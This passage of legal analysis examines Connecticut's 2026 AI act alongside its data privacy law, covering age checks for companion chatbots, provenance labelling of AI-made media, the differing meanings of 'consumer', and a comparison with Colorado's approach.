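The AI act gives chatbot companies a reason to check users' ages, though it doesn't require them to. A company doesn't violate the act's protections for minors if it knew or had reason to believe beforehand that the user was an adult. A driver's license is much stronger evidence of age than a date of birth typed into a form, but it also gives the company a sensitive identification number. Asking everyone for a license would be hard to reconcile with the CTDPA's limits on collecting data.

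Estimating age from a selfie may be a reasonable compromise. Under the CTDPA, measurements from a photograph are biometric data only if the company generates them to identify a specific person, so software that estimates age without identifying anyone should fall outside that category. The estimate can be wrong by several years, so the company could ask for stronger proof only from people who look close to 18. Alternatively, it could give every user the protections meant for minors and collect nothing to check age, but adults who want a romantic companion would probably go elsewhere.

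Starting in 2028, social media companies will have to delete age-check data immediately, but the companion rules don't require this. The CTDPA limits how long a company can keep a known minor's data but sets no deadline for deleting an adult's license photo. The legislature could fix this by applying the social media rule to companion chatbots. Until then, a company can protect itself and its customers by keeping only the result of the age check, such as "over 18".

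### Labels inside pictures and recordings

Since October 1, 2026, section 15 has required some companies to add *provenance data* to AI-made images, audio and video. This data, embedded in a file or its metadata, helps people check where the content came from and whether AI made or changed it. The rule applies to anyone who produces a generator that is open to the public for personal use and has more than one million users a month. The act doesn't say whether those users must be in Connecticut. The state has fewer than four million residents, so counting only Connecticut users would exempt almost every generator.

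If the chatbot company built its own image generator, the rule applies to it because it has 1.4 million users. It must add provenance data to the extent commercially and technically reasonable, and use reasonable methods to make the data hard to remove. The act lists the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, as one such method. Replacing the person in a photo triggers the duty, but cropping the photo or changing its brightness doesn't. The rule also covers the chatbot's recorded voice messages, which count as audio, but not its written replies.

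The label doesn't have to be visible, so a viewer may need special software to read it, and a screenshot of the picture usually won't include the metadata. The rule fits well with the CTDPA because the company doesn't have to include any information about an identifiable person. A label can show that a picture came from the chatbot without revealing that Eli made it.

The duty may have a large gap if the chatbot company licenses its image generator from another developer. The chatbot company didn't create the generator, and section 15 doesn't apply to business-to-business licensing, so each company could say that the duty doesn't apply to it. The Attorney General could argue that the chatbot company "otherwise produces" a generator by building one into its product, but the legislature could settle the matter more reliably by stating that the duty applies to the company that offers the generator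 to the public.

### Four meanings of "consumer"

The two 2026 acts use "consumer" in at least four ways, and several sections don't use the word at all, so a person can have rights under one section but not under another.

| Rules | What they regulate | Whom they protect | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTDPA | Collection, use and sale of personal data | Residents, except in a work or business role | Data on 35,000 consumers, unless the company handles sensitive data or offers data for sale |
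| Genetic testing (privacy act) | Use of samples and genetic data | Individuals physically in the state who take or may take a test | None |
| Streaming advertisements (privacy act) | Volume | Any "person" physically in the state, apparently including a business | None |
| Subscriptions (AI act) | Disclosure of terms | Residents, including those who subscribe for work | None |
| Hiring tools (AI act) | Disclosure of the tool and its data | Applicants and employees | None |
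| AI companions (AI act) | The chatbot's output and design | Anyone who uses one in the state for personal purposes | None |
| AI-made media (AI act) | Data embedded in content | Residents | More than one million users a month |
| Social media (AI act) | Feeds, notifications and default settings | Users in the state, mainly minors | None |

Suppose Carla lives in Springfield, Massachusetts, and works in Hartford. If she uses the chatbot on her lunch break, the companion rules protect her, but the CTDPA and the subscription rule don't because she isn't a Connecticut resident. If she applies from home for a job at the grocery chain's Hartford store, the notice rule seems to cover her as an applicant "for employment in the state". But the definition of a substantial factor mentions only decisions about "an individual in the state", which may exclude her while she is in Massachusetts. The chain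 can avoid the question by sending every applicant the same notice.

The AI act also applies to organizations that the CTDPA exempts. A nonprofit hospital or an insurer has no CTDPA duties to its patients or customers, but the act's hiring rules don't exclude it. It will probably have to notify job applicants, as the grocery chain does.

### How Colorado's approach compares

Colorado's 2024 AI act was a single law covering systems used in many kinds of decisions, in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. It required companies to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and those using the systems had to assess the risks. The legislature replaced it in 2026, before those duties began.

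Colorado's revised law focuses on disclosure and notice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and divides duties between developers and the companies that use their systems. On hiring, the two states are therefore much closer in late 2026 than when Colorado first acted. Connecticut's threshold is narrower than the one in Colorado's 2024 act, which covered systems "capable of altering" a decision. Under that wording, the grocery chain couldn't have argued that a manager would have rejected Ruth anyway.

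The bigger difference now is that Connecticut splits its rules on important automated decisions between two laws. The CTDPA covers housing, lending and education and gives people a right to an explanation where feasible, while the AI act covers employment and gives people only a notice.

Connecticut's narrow rules can address harms that a law about hiring, loan and housing decisions would miss. The state's companion rules, for example, cover what a chatbot company must do when a user mentions suicide. Specific rules are also easier to follow than a general duty to avoid discrimination, at least for a company that knows which ones apply.

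Connecticut could help Ruth without copying Colorado's 2024 law by extending the CTDPA's right to an explanation to job applicants and leaving the rest of the employment exemption in place. Employers would object to the cost of answering thousands of rejected applicants, but they would have to answer only those who asked. They could draw many of the answers from the information that developers must already give them for the notices.
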